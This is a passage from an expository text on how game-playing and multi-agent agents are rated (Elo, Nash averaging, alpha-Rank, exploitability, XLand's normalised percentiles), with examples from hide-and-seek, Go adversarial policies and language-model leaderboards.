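During training, current seekers play current hiders, so the reward curve shows only the diagonal from top left to bottom right. It stays at 50%, which is an average reward of zero in OpenAI's scoring. The other entries show that both sides improved. Late seekers see the early hiders 90% of the time, compared with 50% for early seekers, who see the late hiders only 10% of the time. If both sides had stopped learning, every entry would be close to 50%. If the late seekers had learned to climb into forts but forgotten how to chase, the bottom left entry would be much lower than 90%.

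The late seekers do better than the early ones in every column, so they are better whichever of these hiders they meet. XLand's researchers used a similar rule to compare agents across many different games. Often, though, one seeker does better against hiders that build forts and another does better against hiders that run. The comparison then depends on how much weight each hider gets, and rating methods differ mainly in how they choose those weights.

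Each entry is also an estimate. If a seeker wins half its games, the standard error is 5 percentage points after 100 games and 1.6 after 1,000. A matrix of 20 seekers and 20 hiders with 1,000 games per pair takes 400,000 games, far fewer than the hundreds of millions OpenAI used for training.

### Elo and TrueSkill

The Elo system, developed for chess, reduces the matrix to one number per player. If player i has rating rᵢ and player j has rating rⱼ, the predicted probability that i wins is

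P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

If a seeker rated 1600 meets a hider rated 1400, the seeker's expected score P is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. After the game, the seeker's rating changes by K(S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With K = 32, the seeker gains about 8 points by winning or loses about 24 by losing, and the hider's rating changes by the opposite amount. OpenAI's game has no official winner, so researchers would first have to define a win, for example by giving it to the hiders if they stay out of sight for more than half the scoring steps.

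A large K lets a rating follow an improving agent quickly, but also makes the rating more sensitive to luck. Liu and colleagues set K to only 0.1 in their simulated soccer study because chance strongly influenced match results.

TrueSkill, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel introduced in 2007, stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. A surprising result changes the estimate much more for a new player than for a well-tested one. TrueSkill can also rate the members of a team, by treating the team's strength as the sum of theirs. This assumption is a poor fit for hide-and-seek, which has teams of one to three. The whole team loses the point if any hider is visible, so the worst hider matters more than a sum implies.

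Both systems place all players on a single scale, which constrains their predictions. An expected score of 0.76 means odds of about 3.2 to 1. If A has those odds against B, and B has them against C, Elo multiplies them and predicts that A will beat C with odds of 10 to 1, even if games between A and C turn out differently.

### Why one number can fail

Suppose agent A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Game theorists call such a cycle *non-transitive*. Each agent wins half its games, so all three get the same Elo rating. Elo therefore predicts an even contest for every pair, even though the result of each pairing is certain.

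Now someone enters a copy of A in the tournament, and each agent plays every other equally often.

| Agent | Wins before | Wins after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copy of A | – | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/2 | 2/3 |

C now appears to be the best agent and B the worst, though no agent has changed. Elo ratings fitted to these results put C about 92 points above A and B about 92 points below A. These ratings imply that C has a 74% chance of beating B, even though C has never beaten B.

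Researchers can add copies like this without meaning to. OpenAI's agents spent about 270 million of their first 380 million games in the ramp-defence stage. If researchers saved a policy every 10 million games, about 27 of the first 38 policies would come from that stage. A seeker that was good against this defence would get a high rating because it would face the defence repeatedly.

Such cycles also occur among strong programs. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, compared two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. The version with a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat the version with a policy network, which suggests moves, in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

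Balduzzi and colleagues first tried adding a pair of coordinates (x, y) to each player's rating. Their *multidimensional Elo* adds xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ to the rating difference, so A can be the favourite against B, B against C, and C against A. Its favourite was correct in all three Go pairings, with predictions of 72%, 98% and 55%. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that people can still manipulate these ratings by adding copies of an agent.

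### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed their other method, *Nash averaging*, so that adding copies of an agent would not change the ratings. It uses a game in which two people each choose an agent to play for them without knowing the other's choice. The method finds a Nash equilibrium of this game, which may be a random mixture of agents, and rates each agent by its average result against that mixture.

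In this example, a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1. (Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds, which would be infinite for an agent that always wins.) If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a player who chooses one agent too often can be beaten by an opponent who chooses the agent that beats it. The only safe plan is to choose each agent a third of the time. Against that mixture, A gets 0 from meeting itself, +1/3 from B and −1/3 from C, so its rating is 0, as are the ratings of B and C.

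With the copy included, choosing each of the four agents a quarter of the time is no longer safe, because C would average 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/4 against it. The safe plan gives B and C a third each, and A and its copy a third between them. B then gets −1/3 from the two versions of A and +1/3 from C, so its rating is still 0, and so are the other agents' ratings. The ratings are the same however the two versions of A split their third. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the most even split, a sixth each, so that the method always gives a single answer.

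A rating method with this property is *clone-invariant*. Nash averaging also gives no weight in the mixture to an agent that loses to all the others, so beating that agent does not raise anyone's rating.

For hide-and-seek, one person chooses among the seekers and the other among the hiders. In the matrix of early, middle and late policies, both would always choose the late version. Each seeker's rating is therefore its result against the late hiders, so the three ratings are 10%, 25% and 50%.

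The drawback of Nash averaging is that a tiny change in the results can greatly change a rating. Suppose C beats A in only 51% of games instead of all of them. The safe plan is then to choose A and C almost half the time each and B about 1% of the time, and all three agents still tie at 0. If instead A beats C in 51% of games, A beats everyone and gets all the weight. C's rating falls slightly, to −0.02, but B's falls from 0 to −1. Telling these two cases apart reliably would take about 10,000 games between A and C.

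The ratings also depend on the choice of agents and tasks, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. They applied the method to 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari video games, with one side choosing players and the other choosing the games that were hardest for them. The human tied with the best programs. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the collection contains too many games that suit AI agents and that AI had not yet surpassed people on it. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that the result may depend on just a few games, because one side always looks for the hardest ones. Users also cannot give extra weight to the tasks they care about.

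Nash averaging is still useful for choosing opponents. Liu and colleagues used it to select a fixed set of evaluation teams from a pool of ten soccer teams, so that near-duplicates would not distort the test.

### α-Rank

Nash equilibria are hard to compute in games with more than two players or with partly shared interests, and such games may have many equilibria with no obvious way to choose among them. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) therefore replaces the equilibrium with a simulated process of evolution.

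In a game with equal roles, the process starts with a population of m individuals that all use the same agent. Occasionally one individual switches to a different agent. Individuals tend to copy others that do better, so the newcomer either spreads to the whole population or dies out. If its payoff is higher by Δ, the probability that it takes over is

ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

The parameter α sets how strongly evolution favours the better agent. With m = 50, α = 0.1 and payoffs of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that beats the current one replaces it throughout the population 18% of the time. An equally good agent does so 2% of the time, and one that loses to the current agent does so about once in 100,000 attempts. An agent's score is the long-run share of time the population spends using it.

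With A, B and C, the population goes round the cycle and spends a third of its time on each agent. The probabilities of moving from one agent to another show this cycle, which three equal Elo ratings would not.

But copies do affect α-Rank's rankings. If a copy of A joins and α is large, a population using B can lose to either version of A, so it is replaced twice as fast as before. Populations using A or C can still lose to only one agent. The population therefore spends 2/5 of its time on C, 1/5 on B and 1/5 on each version of A. C again appears better than B only because someone entered A twice.

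For hide-and-seek, α-Rank uses one population of seekers and one of hiders, and scores each combination of a seeker and a hider. With six policies on each side, there are 36 combinations. A game with six roles and 20 candidate policies for each has 64 million, so the calculation takes a lot of computation. Researchers also have to try increasing values of α until the ranking stops changing. If one agent beats all the others, the process spends nearly all its time on that agent at a large α, which leaves little information about which agent is second best.

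Researchers still use the method. For example, *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies it to combinations of policies in games that unfold over time.

### When cycles matter

Ranking agents would be of little use if every game were like rock-paper-scissors, where strategies beat one another in a cycle. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games people enjoy have a structure better suited to ranking. They picture a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the amount of cycling at each skill level. The top is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everyone, wide in the middle because many styles beat one another, and narrow again near perfect play.

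Part of the argument is a proof that very long cycles exist. In Go, two players can use their early moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are following. Each can then win or lose on purpose, depending on the other's strategy. Choosing which strategies lose to which can produce any pattern of results, including a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof doesn't show how often trained agents will fall into such cycles, because nobody trying to win would play this way.

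Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the shape itself by creating about 1,000 players for each of several games, varying how far two search programs looked ahead. They grouped the players by finding a Nash equilibrium, removing every player with a positive weight in it as one group, and repeating this with the remaining players. The groups were largest at intermediate skill levels. This pattern did not appear in some games invented for studying game theory, such as Blotto, where the groups kept growing towards the highest skill levels.

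They also simulated learning with populations of different sizes, at each step replacing the oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, almost all populations reached the strongest players. This supports keeping a variety of opponents during training, especially while agents are still mediocre.

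Elo would then become more trustworthy as agents approach perfect play. But the players tested came mainly from search programs that differed in how far they looked ahead, which makes a clear ranking by skill more likely. None had been trained to find a particular opponent's weakness. The experiments did not include hide-and-seek, and the theory does not directly apply to its unequal roles.

### Opponents trained to defeat one agent

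An agent's *exploitability* measures how badly it does against the worst possible opponent for it. Let u(h, s) be the reward that hiders with policy h get against seekers with policy s, and let v be the reward that perfect hiders could guarantee themselves. The exploitability of h is

E(h) = v − minₛ u(h, s)

In the cycle of A, B and C, v is 0. Someone who always plays A can lose every game, so A has an exploitability of 1, as do B and C. Choosing among the three with equal probability has an exploitability of 0. All four options have a Nash average of 0, so options with equal ratings can differ greatly in how easy they are to beat.

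In a game as large as hide-and-seek, nobody can check every seeker or calculate v. Researchers can instead run the frozen-agent test in both directions, with new seekers against the original hiders and new hiders against the original seekers. Suppose the new seekers reduce the hiders' average reward to −0.4 per step, while the new hiders get +0.7 against the original seekers. The difference is 1.1, and it would be zero if the original pair were in equilibrium. The true gap is at least 1.1 and could be larger, since better training might find stronger opponents.

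In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents against the simulated wrestlers, kickers and runners that Bansal and colleagues had trained through self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. The usual blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while a blocker trained against that runner stopped it in 86%. The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over. Its training took less than 3% as many steps as the runner's.

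Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so the runner did not lose just because its opponent was unfamiliar. To find out how the new blocker won, Gleave and colleagues "blindfolded" the runner by fixing its information about the blocker's position at a typical starting value. The table gives the runner's wins.

| | Usual blocker | Specially trained blocker | Plain average |
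|---|---|---|---|
| Normal runner | 53% | 14% | 33.5% |
| Blindfolded runner | 22% | 99% | 60.5% |

The special blocker evidently won by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. The table is also a real payoff matrix with unequal roles, and a plain average of it is misleading. The average puts the blindfolded runner far ahead because half the blockers in the table are specially trained. In the Nash equilibrium, the usual blocker plays 73% of the time and the special one 27%, and against that mix both runners win 43% of their games.

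The attack worked better against some agents than others. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the trained opponent knelt in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. It beat one wrestler 88% of the time but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others. Gleave and colleagues also trained the runner further against its special blocker, which protected it from that blocker. When they repeated the attack, they found a new blocker that won by physically tripping the runner.

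### Superhuman Go programs and their defences

The simulated runners were never close to perfect play, so more training might have removed their weaknesses. That explanation is harder to apply to the Go program KataGo, which plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically against KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, although KataGo needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level. The opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, because KataGo does not detect the danger in time. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several top Go programs without a computer's help.

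Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

KataGo's developers had already added positions from the attack to its training. The original attacker never beat the resulting program, but further training, using 8% as much computing as the defended program's training, raised the attacker's win rate to 92%. Another attacker found a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

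The second defence was an arms race in which, over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. When they played all the saved versions against one another, both sides generally beat their earlier opponents, much as in the invented hide-and-seek matrix. Yet a separate attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing, beat the final KataGo in 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. An agent can therefore improve steadily against earlier opponents and still have a weakness that a new attacker can learn to exploit with little computing.

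For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The new program also lost to ring attacks, so the original network design cannot be the whole explanation. They suspect self-play, because an agent that meets only opponents that play as it does may never have to learn to handle such positions.

The defences helped somewhat. The strongest attacker against a 2024 version of KataGo won only 56% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, and the program from the arms race was harder to beat when it searched more. But the programs did not learn a general defence from thousands of examples, although people can easily learn to avoid the ring trick.

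These results are consistent with the spinning-top picture, in which cycles shrink near perfect play. They suggest that a program can be far better than every human and still not be near perfect play. OpenAI's hiders also learned through self-play, so their success against the seekers they trained against is only weak evidence that no simple trick would beat them.

### Rating language models

The same problems affect rankings of language models. On the website Chatbot Arena, users submit prompts and choose the better of two models' answers, and the site turns these choices into Elo ratings. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), which compares rating methods, notes that Elo does not take the task into account. A model that is excellent at coding and poor at writing gets a single rating that depends partly on how many users ask about code.

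Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treat the comparison of models as a game with three players. Two choose models and the third chooses a prompt, earning more when the prompt separates the models clearly. To test this method, they compared 17 models on 500 prompts, then added duplicates of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Gemini's Elo ranking fell sharply with 250 duplicates, but it stayed first in their equilibrium ratings even with 500.

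The test shows that the method resists duplicates, but it doesn't show that Gemini was the best model, because Gemini judged the answers and, as Liu and colleagues warn, may have favored its own. The method also needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt. At eight judgments per pair on each prompt, the test required at least 544,000 judgments, far more than a site could collect from users in the same way.

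Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, offer a clone-invariant method for any number of players that avoids having to choose among Nash equilibria. Imagine a referee who draws a choice for every player at once, possibly in a coordinated way. The draw is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player would do better on average by always making the same fixed choice instead. The rating of a choice a′ is the average change in payoff from always making it:

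r(a′) = E[ G(a′, others) − G(a, others) ]

Here a is the choice the referee drew for that player, and G is the payoff. Ratings are never above zero. The method searches for the draw that makes the most tempting fixed choice as unattractive as possible, records that choice's rating, and repeats the search for the remaining choices. Each search is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. In a two-player zero-sum game, the ratings match those from Nash averaging apart from a constant.

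Marris and colleagues applied this to 2024 results on LiveBench, a set of 18 language tasks. Four models tied for first place because each was strong on a different task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro did well at summarising and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at generating code. Elo ratings were almost identical to plain averages, and both separated the four models. The tie describes the results fairly if nobody has decided which tasks matter most, but it does little to help someone who has to choose one model.

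Whether a rating should ignore duplicates depends on where they come from. It clearly should when one person submits the same prompt 250 times to damage a rival. But when 250 people need help with the same problem, the repeats show what users want, and a clone-invariant rating loses that information. Similarly, a hider that will mostly meet seekers like A should be rated mostly on how well it evades A, however many other seekers researchers have trained.

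## Scoring one agent across many different games

Head-to-head results show which hider does best against a given set of seekers. An XLand agent also has to seek, carry cubes, find pyramids and play thousands of other games, which are scored on different scales. Researchers have to combine these scores before they can tell whether the agent is improving.

### Problems with averages

An XLand game lasts 900 steps, and a player can earn at most one point per step. The best possible score is close to 900 if the player starts beside the object it needs, but may be only 20 if the object is at the end of a long maze. In a contest, the best possible score also depends on the opponent. For most games, nobody knows the best possible score.

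Suppose agent X scores 430 in an easy game and 0 in a second game, where the best possible score is 20. Agent Y scores 400 and 20 in the same games. X has the higher average (215 against 210), although it fails completely at a game that Y plays perfectly.

Dividing each score by the best possible one would put the games on the same scale, but failures in some games could still be missed in an average. An agent that scores 0.6 in every game has the same average as one that scores 0.75 in 80% of games and zero in the rest. Stooke and colleagues also considered judging an agent by its worst game, but a single impossible game gives every agent a worst score of zero, and their test set turned out to contain several such games.

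Stooke and colleagues wanted agents that fail completely in as few games as possible, are competent in as many as possible, and have broad rather than narrow ability. These aims can conflict, so they do not rank all agents in a single order. The researchers therefore describe each agent with a list of numbers called *normalised percentiles*.

### From scores to percentiles

The calculation starts with how well an agent π does on a goal g in the least favourable company:

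perf(π, g) = min E[ R(π, g) ]

R is the agent's total reward and E is the average over worlds. The minimum is over the co-players in a pool of known agents, and over the goals those co-players might have. (The accompanying text describes a separate calculation for each game, which would fix the co-players' goals. This fits the test set better, since each test game comes with a goal for every player.)

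The next step estimates the best result anyone could get:

norm(g) = max perf(π, g)

This maximum is over the agents in the same pool, including random mixtures of them. It is the value of a Nash equilibrium of a game in which one side chooses agents to pursue the goal and the other chooses co-players to make the goal as hard as possible to achieve.

The invented example below uses a pool of two hiders and two seekers. Each entry is the number of steps on which the hider stays out of sight.

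| | Patrolling seeker | Chasing seeker | Worst case | Worst case ÷ 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 600 | 200 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Corner hider | 300 | 500 | 300 | 0.75 |
| Runner in 1/3 of games, corner hider in 2/3 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1 |

No other mixture of the two hiders guarantees more than 400 steps, so 400 is the *normaliser* for this goal. Each agent's normalised score is its own worst case divided by the normaliser:

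score(π, g) = perf(π, g) / norm(g)

Neither hider gets a score of 1, although they are the best hiders known, because each has a weakness that the mixture covers.

Finally, the researchers sort an agent's scores from lowest to highest and record each whole percentile from 0 to 50, which gives 51 numbers. The 0th percentile is the agent's score in its worst game, and the 50th is its median score. If the first number above zero is at the 8th percentile, the agent scores above zero in at least 92% of games. Stooke and colleagues use the term *participation* for the share of tasks in which an agent scores above zero.

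The list stops at the median so that an agent cannot make up for failing at many games by excelling at others. Suppose a specialist gets 1 in 45% of games and 0 in the rest, while a generalist gets 0.1 in every game. The specialist's 51 numbers are all zero, so the generalist ranks higher. If the list went up to the 100th percentile, the specialist would be ahead at the top and neither agent would rank above the other. The cut-off is a value judgement, and someone who ranked agents by average score would prefer the specialist, whose average is 0.45 against the generalist's 0.1.

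### When one agent counts as better

Stooke and colleagues count one agent as better than another only if it is at least as good at every percentile and better at one or more. This is called *Pareto dominance*. The table gives invented normalised scores for three agents in five games.

| Game | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Seeking | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
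| Capture the cube | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Navigation | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| **Average** | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

With only five games, the three lowest scores of each agent determine all its percentiles up to the median:

| Percentile | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0th | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 25th | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 50th | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

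A is better than B because it is ahead in every row. C cannot be ranked against either, because it is ahead at the 25th and 50th percentiles but behind at the 0th. C has the highest average by a wide margin, but it can't hide at all.

B is better than A at seeking and navigation, despite A's lead. Each agent's scores are sorted separately, so the 0th percentile is A's seeking score but B's hiding score. An agent that hides perfectly and never finds anyone could even have the same 51 numbers as one that seeks perfectly and never manages to hide.

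### A moving yardstick

The normaliser is limited by the strength of the agents in the pool. Suppose a new hider stays out of sight for 450 steps against either seeker. Its score under the old normaliser is 450/400, or 1.125. Once it joins the pool, the normaliser rises to 450 and the new hider's score becomes 1. The corner hider's score falls from 0.75 to 0.67 and the runner's from 0.50 to 0.44, even though both play exactly as before.

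A new seeker can have a larger effect. Suppose an ambusher joins the pool, and the new hider stays out of its sight for 150 steps, the runner for 180 and the corner hider for 90. These are now the three hiders' worst results, so the normaliser drops to 180 and the runner moves from last place to first with a score of 1.

Changing the normaliser can also undo a ranking between agents. If a new agent tripled the best known result for seeking in the five-game example, A's score for seeking would fall to 0.07 and B's to 0.1. B would then be ahead at the 0th percentile, so A would no longer count as better than B.

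Scores from different stages of a project can therefore be compared only after recalculating them with the same pool. In XLand, the normaliser for the validation set changed each time a generation's best agent joined the co-players. Stooke and colleagues accept this as unavoidable and compare it to theoretical results showing that, in multiplayer games, finding better agents and improving the evaluation are the same problem.

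The co-players and the normaliser stayed fixed for the test set, so the test results of all five generations can be compared directly. The formula limits scores to 1 only for agents in the pool, so the final agent could score higher, and its median on the test set was 112%. This means it did better than the reference agents in at least half the games, not that it played them perfectly.

Nobody can score more than 900 points in 900 steps, so 900 can also serve as a fixed upper limit. Dividing a score by 900 gives a lower bound on its share of the best possible score, and dividing it by the best known result gives an upper bound. The new hider's 450 steps against the two original seekers are therefore between 50% and 100% of the best possible result. Stooke and colleagues used the limit of 900 for their hand-written tasks.

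### Strengths and weaknesses

The measure makes failures easy to see. An agent that scores zero in a tenth of its games has those zeros at the bottom of its list, however well it does in the others. This matters during training because an agent can otherwise raise its average by practising what it is already good at.

Requiring an agent to be at least as good at all 51 percentiles leaves many agents unranked. A difference of 0.01 at one percentile is enough to prevent a ranking, even if it is due to luck. Stooke and colleagues needed a winner, which the full rule often does not provide, so they did not apply it in practice. In the last three generations, one agent could replace another during training if its scores at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles were at least as high and their sum was more than 1% higher. To choose the best agent of each of these generations, they used the 10th percentile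 alone.

A more basic problem is that the score ignores how well random play would do. Suppose a hider moving at random stays out of sight for 300 steps, the agent under test for 400, and the best known hider for 500. The agent's normalised score is 0.8, but its improvement over random play is only half that of the best known hider. In a game where the goal is to hold a distant object, random play earns almost nothing, so a score of 0.8 would represent nearly 80% of the best known improvement. Ranking both scores in one list treats them as equivalent.

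Scoring an agent by its worst case over co-players also makes more sense in competitive games than in cooperative ones. In a cooperative game, the least helpful partner is probably one that never moves, so the score reflects what the agent can do alone. Two agents that differ only in how well they work with a willing partner would get the same score.

The final XLand agent had higher normalised scores in more competitive games. Stooke and colleagues correctly interpret this as a larger improvement over the reference agents in those games. The agent may have been especially good at competitive games, or the reference agents may have been especially bad at them.

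Like rewards and Elo ratings, the 51 numbers can show that an agent has become more capable, but not that it has learned a new strategy.

### Scoring in later work

DeepMind simplified the measure in its next XLand project, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task and must discover hidden rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third. To estimate the best possible score, the researchers trained a copy of AdA further on the test tasks and took its highest reward on each. This removes the need for a Nash equilibrium, but the estimate still depends on how well that one agent performs, so scores above 1 are possible.

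The researchers usually reported the 20th percentile instead of all 51 numbers. A 20th percentile of 0.5 means that the agent scores at least 0.5 in 80% of the games. Their results were much the same at other percentiles, which suggests that the full list would have added little in their case.

The researchers still used Pareto dominance, but in a different role. They wanted agents that do well on the first attempt and also improve with practice, so they compared each agent's median score on hand-written tasks when it had 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 attempts. To get a single number for choosing training settings, they applied Nash averaging, which they set up as a game where one player chooses agents and the other chooses the number of attempts. They write that two agents get equal ratings if neither dominates the other.

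Suppose agents are rated through a game in which one side chooses the number of attempts that keeps scores lowest. One agent scores 0.5 with one attempt and 0.6 with two, while another scores 0.1 and 0.7. Neither agent is better in both cases, but that side will always choose one attempt, so the ratings are 0.5 and 0.1. Since most agents do worst on their first attempt, the rating may largely ignore improvement with practice, unless the researchers adjusted for this before calculating it.

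Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 take other approaches. *Agentick* (2026), which tests agents on 37 tasks at four levels of difficulty, includes the baseline that XLand's score lacks:

score = (agent − random) / (reference − random)

Random play gets 0 and the strongest available reference policy gets 1. Agents can score above 1 because some reference policies are not optimal. The final result is a plain average, so it can hide failures, a problem Stooke and colleagues wanted to avoid. However, the benchmark also reports averages for each category of task.

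Subtracting a baseline can itself hide differences between agents. Melting Pot 2.0 scaled scores so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1. Agapiou and colleagues expected these to be a random agent and an agent trained directly on the test scenario. In one scenario, however, the random agent scored a large negative number, far below every other agent. If random play gets −900 and two trained agents get 0 and 100, the trained agents' normalised scores are 0.9 and 1, and an important difference between them nearly disappears.

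*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which measures how well language models learn unfamiliar games from experience, divides each score by a reference score for that game. One of its measures averages the best result from each of several series of attempts, so an agent that succeeds once gets credit even if it then fails. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) compares models by speed instead of points. Roughly, a model scores 4 if it needs 5 rounds of play to get as far as a base model gets in 20.

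Another option is to compare ranks instead of putting scores on a common scale. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks with results in units as different as kilograms and megabits per second, argues that no single normalisation can make the results comparable without strong assumptions. It ranks the competing methods on each task and averages the ranks. In the five-game example, C would come first with an average rank of 1.6, followed by A with 2.0 and B with 2.4. Ranks need no estimate of the best possible score, but C's complete failure at hiding affects its average no more than a narrow third place would. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* describes a related approach from voting theory, which treats the ranking of agents on each of 57 Atari games as a vote.

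Research on learning algorithms often uses the *interquartile mean*, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. *ANO* (2026) reports it for Atari games, along with the mean and the median, with scores scaled so that random play is 0 and a human reference score is 1. Leaving out the extremes makes the result less sensitive to luck, but it also discards the lowest quarter of the scores, where XLand's measure is used to detect failures.

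The choice between averaging and taking the worst case also applies to opponents. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests language models in games that mix cooperation and competition, gives each type of opponent equal weight by default and averages the results. That method would give both the runner and the corner hider an average of 400 steps, although the runner's worst result is 200 and the corner hider's is 300. The average suits a known mix of opponents, but the worst case is a better guide if opponents can learn the agent's habits.

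## Agents that bring skills learned elsewhere

OpenAI's agents learned all their skills by playing hide-and-seek. Two later groups of agents brought skills from elsewhere and did not need millions of practice games of hide-and-seek first. DeepMind's XLand agents had practised hundreds of thousands of other games in the simulator where they played hide-and-seek, and the players in *AgentGarten* used a pretrained model that already contained general knowledge of tools and space.

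### How XLand's agents trained

XLand's agents learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the hard part was choosing what they should practise. Many randomly generated tasks are so hard that a beginner earns nothing, or so easy that a better agent has nothing left to learn. Stooke and colleagues therefore tried out each new task first. The current agent played it ten times, and so did a player that acted at random. The task entered training only if it passed three checks:

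- The agent rarely got a high score, so the task was not too easy.
- The agent usually beat the random player by some margin, so the task was not too hard.
- The random player did badly.

For example, the thresholds might admit a task only if the agent never earns more than 450 of the 900 possible points, the agent beats the random player by more than 2 points in all ten games, and the random player averages less than 5 points. The limit on the random player's average would exclude many hiding games, because a hider that wanders at random is often out of sight and so earns points. Each agent had its own thresholds, and population-based training, which DeepMind also used for its soccer and Capture the Flag agents, adjusted them as the agent learned.

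Training ran in five generations. From the second generation on, new agents spent their first 4 billion steps learning partly by imitating the previous generation's best agent. They imitated it only when they were not earning reward. Imitation was meant to help them find reward, after which they could improve on their teacher. The best agent of each generation also joined the pool of co-players.

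The first two generations used an unusual reward. If rₜ is the game's reward at step t, the agent received

|rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

The altered reward is 1 whenever the goal changes from unsatisfied to satisfied or back, and 0 otherwise. An agent whose goal is to hold a cube earns a point for picking it up and another for putting it down. Agents cannot observe their reward to check whether they have satisfied their goal, so under the normal reward they risk losing reward by touching anything. The altered reward encourages them to keep changing things, which is useful practice early in training. From the third generation on, agents trained on the normal reward.

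Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Agents trained from scratch with the full method scored in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Without the task filter and the altered reward, they learned nothing useful. In a later test, removing the filter alone cut the agents' 10th-percentile score by about 65%, while removing population-based training cut it by about 20%. The generations also helped, as the fifth did better than the fourth even when both trained for the same length of time.

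As the agents improved, the filter passed them tasks with stronger co-players, more competitive games and fewer alternative ways to earn reward. Nobody programmed this progression. It resembles an autocurriculum, except that the new problems came from a task generator as well as from opponents.

### Results on the held-out tasks

| Measure on the test set | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
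|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median | 79% | 112% |

The percentiles are shares of the best known score for each game. After two generations, the agents could score in almost every game, and later generations mainly made brief successes last longer. On the 42 hand-written tasks, the final agent averaged 585 points, at least 65% of the best possible result.

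According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps over 3.4 million tasks. That is about 65 games per task. XLand's agents needed no practice at hide-and-seek, but they trained for longer than the roughly 110 billion steps that OpenAI's hiders took to learn their last defence.

### Playing hide-and-seek for the first time

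Stooke and colleagues describe how the final agents of the last two generations, the fourth and fifth, played hide-and-seek. As hider, the fourth-generation agent moved erratically, which made it hard to keep in view. The fifth-generation agent moved away from the seeker, often up a ramp and over to the far side of a platform, which forced the seeker to go the long way round. As seeker, the fourth-generation agent searched until it found the hider and then stood still, even when the hider was about to leave its view. The fifth-generation agent followed the hider closely and rarely lost sight of it.

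These strategies are sensible, though much simpler than OpenAI's forts. This difference doesn't show that general training produces less inventive hiders, because XLand's hiders have no preparation phase and can't lock objects, though in some worlds they have a gadget that briefly freezes one.

The researchers also saved 13 copies of the fifth-generation agent, 10 billion steps apart, and had each copy play seeker against every copy as hider in 1,000 worlds. Later copies generally did better in both roles, with no sign of forgetting. As later copies were added to the comparison, the Nash equilibrium choice of hider at first kept moving to the newest copy, while the choice of seeker stayed with the oldest. Then the choice of seeker began moving to newer copies, and the choice of hider stopped moving. This pattern reversed several times.

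The copies had never trained against one another, although their results look like an arms race. Stooke and colleagues think the improvements came from other games, including ones where the agent had to see another player who was pursuing an unrelated goal. A small change in the results can also make an equilibrium jump, so some of the reversals may be noise. A lead that alternates between two sides is therefore not enough to show that they are responding to each other. OpenAI's study provides better evidence of this, because each defence blocked the attack that came before it.

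It is harder to say how new the game was to the agents. The exact game was kept out of training, but DeepMind mentions a similar one among the games XLand offers for training, in which each player must see the other without being seen. An agent that had practised it would know most of what hide-and-seek requires. The result does show that an agent can combine familiar skills when given a new goal.

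### Experimentation, tool use and switching plans

Several other tasks show how the agent handles unfamiliar situations.

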